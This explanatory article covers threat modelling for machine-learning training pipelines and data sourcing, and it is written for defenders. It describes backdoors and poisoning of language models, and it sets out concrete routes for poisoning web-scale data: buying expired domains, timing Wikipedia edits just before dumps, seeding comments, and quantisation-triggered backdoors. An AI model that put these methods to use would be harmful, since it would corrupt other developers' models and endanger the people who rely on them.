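# Threat modeling for machine learning training pipelines and data sourcing

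## What a training pipeline is and what a threat model asks about it

A training pipeline is the sequence of steps that produces a machine learning model, from collecting data to saving the final weights. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Almost nobody builds a pipeline alone. The text comes from the public web, much of the code from volunteers, the example answers from hired workers or other companies' models, and the computers often from a cloud provider. Each of these is an entry point, a place where someone outside the trainer's control can supply data, code, weights or gradients (the numerical corrections from which a model learns). A threat model is a structured account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, where they can get in and what would stop them.

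### How a language model is made

The public knows little about how most advanced models are developed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). One exception is Olmo 3, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, released in late 2025 with the data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of their development.

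The team started with 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted the plain text from about 252.6 billion documents. Filters then removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. This eliminated 84.6% of the documents. Deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies, cut the remainder to 9.7 billion. A small classifier scored each page for quality. The team repeated the best pages up to seven times in the final mix and left out many of the worst. A tokeniser then split the text into tokens, short pieces that each have a number, because a model works on numbers. The final mix held 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl.

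In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. The software periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, often with the optimiser's state, from which training can resume after a crash. The 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 45 days, using 512 specialised chips at first and 1,024 later. Two short stages followed, one to strengthen mathematics, code and reasoning (midtraining) and one to teach the model to handle long documents. The result was a base model, which others can adapt by further training.

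A base model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, which covers all later training that shapes behaviour, fixes this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate complete answers to example requests. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and a scoring program rewards the good ones. The Olmo 3 program compares mathematics results with a known answer, runs tests on code, and uses another language model to judge open conversation. Release follows training. The institute put the weights online for anyone to download, while a company that sells access keeps them on its own servers.

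| Stage of Olmo 3 (32B) | What went in | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, papers and code | Anyone with a website, academic authors, GitHub users, Wikipedia editors |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, more than half labelled synthetic | Other models, other laboratories' datasets, the web again |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.25 million prompts with answers | Chatbot users and open datasets for the prompts; largely Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 for the answers |
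| Preference training | 200,000 prompts with two answers each | Open datasets for the prompts; a large and a small Alibaba model for the answers |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts with answers, tests or a judge | Public mathematics, code and chat datasets; an Alibaba model as judge |

Hired workers barely appear in that table, which is not typical of the industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning still take large amounts of human labour, though synthetic data is reducing the need for it.

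The order of stages has become fairly standard. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same sequence for a model trained on AMD chips. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a less orderly process that mixes supervised examples with records of the model's own attempts at tasks in simulated environments. The model produces these records during the run, so nobody can inspect them beforehand.

A firm that only fine-tunes an open model has a much shorter pipeline. It downloads a base model, perhaps continues pretraining on text in its own language or field, and then does some or all of the post-training. It never handles a web crawl, but it inherits whatever the original developer's crawl put into the weights.

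### The four questions

Threat modelling is an established practice in software engineering. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces it to four questions about what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* uses "good enough" in the last question. Shostack warns that people who reword the questions usually lose something. For a training pipeline, though, it helps to break up the question of what can go wrong, because attackers and their entry points vary so much. The working questions then become what the team is protecting, from whom, where attackers can enter, and what would stop them. This list leaves out the check on the team's own work, so the team has to remember to do it separately.

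In one step of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, the pipeline runs it against a set of tests, and the model receives a reward if the program passes.

We need to protect the reward, because the model will learn to do whatever earns it. We also need to protect the machine that runs the program. The main threat to both is whoever wrote the tests. Ettinger and colleagues used the tests from two public datasets directly and had models write tests for the other datasets. An attacker would enter through the dataset download, which is a trust boundary, a point where material passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and should be checked.

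The defense needed depends on which of the two assets an attacker is after. The team runs the programs on a cloud service, away from the training machines. It did this for speed and memory, but the separation also limits what hostile code could reach. It does not stop a test from rewarding a bad program. Where models had written the tests, the team kept only problems whose sample solution passed more than 80% of them, and deleted the tests that the solution failed. This catches mistakes, but it would miss a flaw shared by the solution and the tests.

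### Poisoning and how researchers measure it

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates it from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's weights directly. What the attacker tampers with matters as much as how they do it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that "poisoning" covers tampering with pretraining text, preference data and even the benchmarks developers use to test a model.

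A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces the well-known example of an image classifier that mistakes a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the tester would have to find the trigger. The attack also requires someone to present the trigger to the finished model, so NIST describes backdoors as needing control of both training data and later inputs.

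Poisoning can also work without a special phrase or mark. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on fine-tuning data, the poisoned model inserts content the attacker chose whenever a user asks for a certain kind of task, and behaves normally otherwise.

Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. If a model misbehaves on 90 of 100 inputs that contain the trigger, the rate is 90%. The rate means little by itself, because a model that misbehaves just as often without the trigger has no backdoor, and its developer will notice that it is broken. A careful experiment therefore also reports behaviour on clean inputs. *PoisonForge* also requires the quality of ordinary answers to stay close to that of a model trained on clean data.

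Poison count and poison rate are easy to confuse. If a dataset holds *N* clean examples and *M* malicious ones, the count is *M* and the rate is *M*/(*N* + *M*). How hard it is to poison a large dataset depends on which of them determines an attack's success. Olmo 3's pretraining mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents. If an attack needed a poison rate of 0.1%, the attacker would have to get about three million pages into the mix. If it needed a fixed count, a larger dataset would be no harder to poison than a small one. Earlier work mostly assumed that the rate mattered, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the count does.

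### Three kinds of harm

An attacker who reaches a pipeline can make the model learn wrong behaviour, run code on the trainer's machines, or steal data and methods.

Wrong behaviour in a model ranges from a backdoor to a slight bias to a loss of accuracy. Running unauthorized code is a conventional computer intrusion, but machine learning adds some unusual ways to do it, such as model files that execute instructions when opened. Theft may involve private records in the training data, the model's weights, or the training recipe, such as the proportions in which a developer mixes data sources.

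These call for different defences, because a clean dataset does not stop a malicious software package and isolating the training machines does not correct a false document. But an attacker can use one kind of harm to cause the other. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry guide, gives the example of a compromised package whose code silently modifies training data, so that the model learns something wrong. Smith and Ingram think that for an attacker who already has access to the systems, such intrusions are often more practical than the mathematical attacks common in the academic literature. Someone who builds a threat model only from research papers on poisoning will therefore probably neglect stolen passwords.

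### Who the attackers are

Sorting attackers by which parts of the pipeline they can affect is more useful than sorting them by what they want, because someone with a grudge and someone with a political motive can post the same web page.

An anonymous web publisher can put up pages, edit wikis or leave comments without anyone's permission, but cannot make a crawler fetch the text or a filter keep it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining data, which any outsider can attempt to poison, from later stages, where attacks assume access that an arbitrary web user lacks. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because text from outsiders can also reach later stages. More than 76,000 of Olmo 3's fine-tuning prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot, though DeepSeek's R1 wrote the new answers.

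How much the publisher knows also matters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that open projects such as Olmo reveal their exact sources and share their curation tools, which an attacker could use to get past the filters. Nobody has yet established how much this helps. The paper also identifies languages with little text online as a particular concern, because an attacker needs fewer pages to make up a large share of that text.

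Contractors write examples, rate answers or sell finished datasets. They contribute little data compared with a web crawl, but it goes straight into the stages that shape the model's behaviour. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes instruction data from crowdsourcing and open-source communities as hard to vet. *PoisonForge* sets precise limits on such an attacker, who can add a small number of request-and-answer pairs but cannot alter the base model, the training algorithm, the order of the data or the hidden instructions the model receives in use.

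A supplier provides something the trainer builds on, such as a base model, a software library or rented machines. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches a target by compromising something it gets from a supplier, and one successful attack may reach many trainers at once. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that common machine learning tools contain millions of lines of code from thousands of contributors. An attacker may change an obscure component, and NIST mentions the random number generator as an example.

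Insiders already have access to the pipeline. The Coalition for Secure AI explains that different teams usually handle different stages and store the model between stages, so careless permissions or missing signatures could let an employee alter the weights without anyone noticing.

A state has the money and patience to acquire every type of access that other attackers have, though it has no special type of its own. It can publish pages in bulk, place an employee, pressure a supplier or break in. CSET expects Chinese and Russian government hackers to take an interest because they have carried out many operations against ordinary software. That is a reasonable inference, but those operations are not documented cases of states poisoning models.

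### Why a poisoned model differs from a buggy program

Nobody can fix a poisoned model the way programmers usually fix an ordinary bug, by finding the faulty line, correcting it and releasing a patch. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, what a model has learned is spread across a vast number of weights rather than stored in a specific location. The effects of a few malicious documents are mixed with those of billions of harmless ones, and reading the weights does not reveal which document caused which effect.

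Contamination in a base model can also spread, because anyone who fine-tunes the model starts from a copy of its weights and may pass the contamination on to the next user. Later training does not reliably remove it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites two earlier studies in which behaviour planted during pretraining survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Users can fix faulty software by installing a patch, but a corrected base model does not fix the models that people have already built on the old one.

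Removing poisoned data may require retraining the model, and the cost depends on the stage at which the data entered. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days, which Ettinger and colleagues value at $2.75 million in compute. Post-training took only nine of those days, so removing poisoned fine-tuning examples would mean repeating nine days of training at most, while removing poisoned web pages from the pretraining data could mean repeating nearly the whole run.

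Developers sometimes discard faulty training even when no attack is involved. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a data-splitting error found partway through supervised fine-tuning, after which the developers discarded the affected run and rebuilt the curriculum. They could do this because they knew which run was faulty and had kept an earlier checkpoint. A developer whose data has been poisoned may not know when the problem began or which examples caused it, and retraining on the same data would reproduce it.

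## How lifecycle frameworks organise the analysis

Since 2019, companies, standards bodies and research groups have published frameworks that teams can use to look for threats to AI systems. Most follow a model from its data to its use. The frameworks overlap a good deal, and Fortune (2026) described the field as fragmented, with competing recommendations and no consensus about where a team should begin. The frameworks differ mainly in how they divide up the problem, so a team working through a list of components will notice different threats from one working through a list of attackers' tactics.

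### What each framework is built from

Microsoft's guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, consists largely of questions for a security review. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) chose this format to give security engineers and data scientists, who rarely have the same skills, a structured way to talk to each other. They tell teams to assume that attackers have already reached both the training data and the company that provides it. The resulting questions include "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Teams are also asked whether they could trace a bad record to the moment it entered the dataset, whether they could go back to an earlier model, and whether the data provider has any way to tell customers about a break-in.

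They include the provider because a trusted source can start supplying bad data without any visible change. In their example, a company collects data on oil futures from a well-known website. An attacker later breaks into the site and changes the data, but the company's own systems work as before.

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the research group Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), divides a generic system into nine components: raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm (which runs the finished model) and outputs. It assigns 78 risks to these components. The risks include both attacks and engineering mistakes, such as overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and performs poorly on new data. In 2024 BIML listed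 81 risks for large language models. McGraw places 23 of them inside the "black box" foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which others build, and thinks they call for regulation. A firm that downloads such a model can do little about these risks except choose its supplier carefully.

MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs a widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks called ATT&CK and a counterpart for AI called ATLAS. ATLAS is organised by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at a given point, such as learning about the target or getting into its systems. Each tactic includes techniques, the specific ways of achieving that goal. The November 2025 version had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI. Those numbers are now out of date because MITRE has moved to monthly releases, as Cunningham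 and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong output, extract private information, or get around the owner's restrictions on use. Access may mean control over some of the training data, the model's weights or documents the model reads while in use, or only the ability to send the model queries. This vocabulary is the most precise of these frameworks, and it is useful for checking whether two people mean the same thing by "poisoning".

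The Coalition for Secure AI's 2025 guide provides tables that pair threats with mitigations in each of four categories: data, model, application and infrastructure. This division suits a team that buys most of what it uses, because data vendors, model publishers, software maintainers and cloud providers are usually different organisations with different contracts.

The Coalition also complains that ATLAS and other well-known frameworks concentrate on deployed models and neglect the development pipeline. It describes the resources of the OWASP AI Exchange, a project from the group best known for its lists of web vulnerabilities, as focused on threats to generative AI. The complaint about ATLAS is partly justified, since all the new techniques in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for September 2025 concern AI agents or other language model applications already in use. It would be unfair to Marshall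 and colleagues, who start with training data and call poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning.

### A procedure and a worked example

Using these frameworks together is easier than choosing between them. A team that combines them can, in sequence, draw the stages, list the inputs and suppliers, mark the trust boundaries, name the attackers, estimate the damage, choose controls and give each control an owner.

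Suppose a firm sells software to hospitals and wants a model that drafts discharge summaries from doctors' notes. It downloads an open model to fine-tune. Its hospital customers provide 40,000 old notes, and a labelling vendor has 50 people mark the diagnoses, drugs and allergies in each note and write a good summary of it. Rare conditions hardly appear in the notes, so the firm has another company's language model write 10,000 more examples.

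The drawing starts with downloading the model and exporting the notes, then covers removing patients' names, labelling, writing extra examples, mixing, fine-tuning and testing. It also includes the step before release in which the firm compresses the model to run on a hospital's own computers. Checking the drawing against BIML's nine components helps catch omissions such as evaluation, which is easy to leave out because nothing from that stage ships to customers. When McGraw and colleagues tried the exercise on Google's translation system, they could not completely fill in even the first component, because Google had not made clear where all its data came from. A firm may find similar gaps when it draws its own pipeline.

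The next step is to list what enters at each stage and who supplies it. Marshall and colleagues insist that the list include data providers as well as open-source software. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that records each data source's version, origin, checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes), contents and any processing. It also recommends recording the proportions in which the trainer combines the sources, since someone who changes them can alter the model without editing any documents. If the hospital firm repeats its rare-disease examples five times in training, the model also trains on any mistake in them five times.

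Some inputs have more than one supplier. The extra examples depend on both the company whose model generated them and whoever wrote the requests. The labelling vendor may subcontract some of its work to a supplier the firm has never heard of.

The firm then marks the trust boundaries. Material crosses one when the base model arrives, the vendor returns its labels, the other company's model returns its examples, the training software installs packages from the internet, or the firm loads a saved checkpoint back from rented storage. A contract with the vendor does not remove the boundary, because the contract does not bind an intruder in the vendor's systems. The firm also sends the notes, which contain medical histories, to the vendor and perhaps, as samples to imitate, to the company whose model writes the extra examples, so a diagram that shows only incoming material would miss a route for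 theft.

For each crossing, the firm names an attacker and the access that attacker would need, which the NIST categories help to identify. A hostile labeller controls part of the training data but not the weights, and probably does not know which base model the firm uses. The publisher of the base model controls the weights before fine-tuning and sees none of the notes. If either plants a backdoor, getting its trigger to the finished model is not very hard in a hospital, because staff paste referral letters and patients' messages into the notes.

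McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data, so the firm should record both. Each of the 50 labellers handles about 800 notes, which is only 2% of the total but gives one person many chances to poison the data.

The firm now estimates what an attack would do and how likely the firm is to notice it. If a labeller consistently leaves penicillin allergies out of the summaries, the model might learn to do the same, which would endanger patients. Its other summaries would stay good, so average accuracy would barely change. Marshall and colleagues make a similar distinction when they rate severity, labelling poisoning aimed at particular outputs "critical" and poisoning that spoils a dataset in general "important".

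Testing may not reveal the missing allergies if the same vendor labelled the test notes. Those labels may omit allergies too, in which case the model's omissions would be scored as correct.

This makes it fairly easy to choose a control. Clinicians from the hospitals should independently label the test notes, with extra cases that involve allergies and doses. The same test set would also help against errors in the model-written examples and some kinds of tampering with the base model, so it is more useful than a control that addresses only one entry point. It would not stop a software package from copying patients' notes, however, so other threats need different controls. For tampering with a model's source code, the Coalition for Secure AI lists a rule that two people review every change, and for tampering with weights, it lists restricted storage and signatures.

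Finally, each control needs a named owner with the authority to stop a training run. The Coalition says that responsibility becomes hard to determine when many organisations take part, and the same can happen inside one firm. If the purchasing department signs the contract with the labelling vendor and the data team receives the files, each may assume the other has checked them. The owner can also test the control, for instance by adding notes with deliberate mistakes to a batch and counting how many the reviewers find.

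The result might look like this before the firm adds any new controls.

| Entry point | Possible attacker | Effect | Existing check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | The publisher, or someone with its password | Hidden behaviour carries over into the firm's model | Checksum on the download | An honest copy of a bad model passes |
| Base model's file | Anyone who can replace the file | Code runs on the firm's machine when the file opens | Malware scan | The machine that opens the file can also read patients' notes |
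| Hospital notes | A patient or outside clinic whose text staff paste in | Planted text enters the training data | Software that removes names | Nobody looks for text aimed at the model |
| Vendor's labels | A labeller, or an intruder at the vendor | Summaries leave out certain allergies | The vendor's spot checks | The vendor is checking its own work |
| Model-written examples | The other model's developer, or whoever wrote the requests | Wrong advice about rare conditions | Length and format checks | No clinician reads the examples |
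| Training packages | A maintainer, or someone with the maintainer's password | Code steals notes or changes data | Fixed version numbers | The list omits packages that other packages install |
| Checkpoints in rented storage | An insider at the firm or the cloud provider | Altered weights enter when training resumes | Login required | Nobody verifies a checkpoint before loading it |
| Test notes | The same labelling vendor | A faulty model passes | Minimum accuracy score | Test labels may repeat the errors in the training labels |

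### Where the approach is weak

Eight rows are manageable, but a catalogue of 84 techniques is not much help to a firm that can afford only three new controls this year. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not cover how an organisation should decide what to do about the attacks they classify, because the acceptable level of risk depends on the organisation and the use. That is reasonable for a taxonomy, but it means the firm has to get its priorities from somewhere else.

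In September 2025 MITRE began to give each ATLAS technique a maturity level. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one in a staged attack or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the ATLAS website that lets users sort techniques by level. The levels help users judge the evidence for a technique, but they are a poor substitute for a ranking of risk. A poisoning technique that criminals often used without detection would remain "feasible", and a "realized" technique may require access that the hospital firm gives to no one.

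BIML ranks the ten most important of its 78 risks. The first is adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a finished model, although McGraw and colleagues concede that these may get disproportionate attention. Data poisoning ranks second and is the natural starting point for a team concerned with training. Two other risks in the top ten, overfitting and poor reproducibility, can arise without an attacker.

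Shostack, who wrote about the four questions, has a more basic objection to the full list. In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*, he finds it hard to tell some of the risks apart, such as data confidentiality and insecure data storage, and points out that the list mixes things attackers do, things that go wrong, and the consequences. He considers the list more useful as an analysis than as a tool for doing one, and he expects working through it to take longer than a session with STRIDE, an established checklist of six types of software threat. His view seems right for a small firm, which could use the nine components to check its drawing and consult the individual risks only when a row in its table is unclear.

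Attacks that enter at one stage and take effect at another are a harder problem. For example, developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can build a model that looks harmless at full precision and becomes harmful after a widely used form of quantisation. Smith and Ingram describe the same weakness in models that detect objects in images, where the small changes made by compression trigger the attack. The hospital firm tests its model before compressing it, so someone who reviewed the download or the test results would find nothing wrong. The person responsible for compression would have no reason to suspect an attack, because nobody outside the firm supplies anything at that stage.

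The frameworks partly address this. McGraw and colleagues add a separate list of ten system-wide risks, which Shostack thinks complements the component lists well. They also cross-reference some risks between components, so the danger of building on a compromised base model appears under both data and model. ATLAS has a different advantage because its tactics follow an attacker's progress across the boundaries between the developer's teams. The firm could easily add a column to its table for the stage at which each effect would appear. It should also test the compressed model, which is the version hospitals will use.

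Probability is the weakest part of the procedure because nobody knows how often attackers poison training data. If a firm writes "5% a year" in its table, that number is invented. The *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the subject more empirical. It collects 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. It uses a language model to help match them to stages of development. The collection includes threats that its compilers could not find in ATLAS, so it is useful for checking coverage.

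The paper cannot supply the missing probabilities, because well over half of its threats come from the research literature, which reflects what interests researchers and may have little to do with what attackers do. The paper is also inconsistent about which stages are most affected. Its abstract emphasises pretraining and inference (the use of a finished model), while its introduction names testing, inference, training and data collection. The paper also lists the language model GPT-2 as a convolutional network, which is a different type of model. These are reasons to treat its counts with caution.

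Better testing will not easily fill the gap. Vassilev and colleagues report that papers on defences routinely use different assumptions and methods, so their results cannot be compared. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that no benchmark can currently measure whether an AI system is secure. It compares AI security today to software security in 1998 and instead recommends managing risk through good assurance processes (careful routines for building and checking a system).

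Marshall and colleagues' assumption of compromise is practical because a team that assumes an attack has happened does not need to know how likely it was. The team can ask whether it would notice the attack, how much harm would follow and how it would recover, and it can answer some of these questions by experiment. The hospital firm could suppose that one of its 50 labellers is hostile, plant 800 faulty notes in a trial run and see what the model learns. It cannot do this for every supplier, but it can choose which ones to test based on the harm to patients and the difficulty of detection, which it knows something about.

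## How attackers can get data into web-scale collections

A developer who trains on the public web has no list of the people who wrote its data, whereas the hospital firm can find out who its 50 labellers are. Common Crawl, the archive behind most of Olmo 3's pretraining text, holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Its most frequent domains include blogspot.com, fandom.com and wikipedia.org, where people can publish text without owning a website.

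Most research on poisoning assumed the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an outsider with little money could do it reliably, and found two ways.

### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses paired with captions, and anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images from the original sites. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion entries, and its images would fill several hundred terabytes. That size, along with copyright and privacy concerns, discourages maintainers from distributing copies.

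The list of addresses is fixed at publication, but the content at those addresses can change. An address that led to a photograph of an apple when the maintainer visited may lead to something else two years later, and the download program will not normally detect the change. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

The simplest version of this attack is to buy an expired domain that the dataset links to. The attacker can then serve any image at the old addresses, and every later download of the dataset will collect it, so the attacker does not need to know when downloads will happen. The attacker cannot change the captions or add entries, because those are in the maintainer's list.

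Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and later added three newer ones. These seven show the range:

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
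| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

Older lists tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so some of its domains had already expired on the day it was released. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought domains hosting at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

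An attacker may need to control very little of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues altered their own copy of LAION-400M to make a model classify an unrelated picture as, for example, an apple. They chose 1,000 entries with "apple" in the caption, all on domains that were for sale, and replaced the image in each with the unrelated picture. They did this for ten labels at once, then trained a model to match images with text. The attack worked for six of the ten labels, although they altered only 0.00025% of the dataset for each. A similar attack made a safety filter reject about nine in ten of the harmless pictures they chose.

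An attack on an old list matters only if people still download from it. The team bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged requests to them for a year, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched CC3M and LAION-400M for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The only match belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image, so the team found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

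### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live pages and instead publishes complete copies, called dumps. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time would probably miss the dump. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker predicts when the copying program will reach an article and edits it just beforehand. Even if volunteers soon revert the edit, it remains in the dump.

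When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia dumps, they began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each processing its share of the articles in numerical order at a steady speed. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, published the starting time. If the new dump starts at time *s*, and the previous one started at *s*′ and reached an article at *t*′, the new dump should reach that article at about *s* + (*t*′ − *s*′). Wikimedia does not publish *t*′, but the team could estimate it by checking which edits the previous dump included. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

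An attacker who wants a malicious edit to appear in a Wikipedia dump has to make it before the article is copied, but late enough that volunteers don't revert it first. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with the best timing could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They based this estimate on records of past edits and made none themselves. They acknowledge that limits on rapid editing and bans would make an attack on that scale very difficult. The figure is more useful as the average chance, about one in fifteen, that a single well-timed edit gets into the dump. An attacker targeting one article can try again at the next dump.

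Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier targets because their dumps are shorter and more predictable. Of 35 languages other than English, 22 were more vulnerable than English, and the estimate for one reached 25.3%. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

### What hashes and delays cost

A maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a checksum that an attacker cannot practically forge. The download program then discards any image that does not match its hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, maintainers added hashes to six datasets: CC3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION lists. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

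That was the situation in 2024, when the final version of the paper appeared. Three datasets released after the first version still had no hashes. Publishing hashes also does little good if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, another collection of faces, both had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. A trainer who downloads an image list today should therefore find out whether it has hashes and whether the download software checks them.

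Checking images against their original hashes also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website resizes an image or saves it in another format. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original hash. A strict check would have thrown away the other 1.8 million. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it. LAION-400M's maintainers made hashes optional because many people care more about a model's accuracy than its security.

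The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the past decade lacks those checks. The reviewers have a point about novelty, but the reply matters more to anyone about to download one of these datasets. Like the hospital firm's checksum on its base model, hashes detect only later changes, so an image that was malicious from the start will pass.

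One proposed defense for Wikipedia is to copy articles into the dump in random order. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the dump took 24 hours, an attacker who edited every article at the start would fail on about 90% of them (1 − 2.5/24). As a second defense, Wikimedia could hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before release. Lengthening the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%.

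Both methods make the data slightly older and give moderators some extra work. Neither helps much with neglected articles or with small editions with few moderators. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the dumps. A trainer could probably get some of the same protection by comparing two successive dumps and dropping text that had disappeared by the second, but would also lose some good text that editors had rewritten.

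### Comments, code and shared datasets

People who cannot edit a site can often comment on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a comment would reach a training set, using simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. Of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl, 3.4% had comments. About 72% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the later filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that a random page would carry an attacker's comment into the training set.

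Suppose an attacker wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset, the number that was enough in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages but would post only about 6,300 comments, because most of the pages have no comment section. A simple automated program could do that. This estimate probably understates the difficulty, because only about 23% of the pages with comments accept them without an account, and the method cannot detect spam filters that run on a site's server.

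Advertisements hardly work as a route, although they look even easier because anyone can buy them. The same study checked more than a million advertising slots and found no text advertisements in the crawled pages. Most slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even with the scripts running, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that the text extractor could not read.

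Attackers can publish new projects in code repositories or take over ones that people already trust. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes two takeovers. In 2018, an attacker used a Python library author's stolen password to add code that leaked secret keys. In the other case, an overworked volunteer gave a popular library to a new maintainer, who altered it to steal Bitcoin. Both attackers targeted people who ran the code, but a crawler that collected either project for training would have taken the altered files too.

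Public dataset hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face give an attacker more control than an expired domain does, because whoever uploads a dataset chooses both the examples and the labels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, says it is not practical for any single organisation to vet such resources fully.

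### Attempts to seed the web

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It had about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

The evidence of intent is circumstantial. Riddle reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found that the sites had almost no genuine visitors and concluded that their main purpose was to taint training data. That is plausible, but there are other reasons to publish articles that few people read. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

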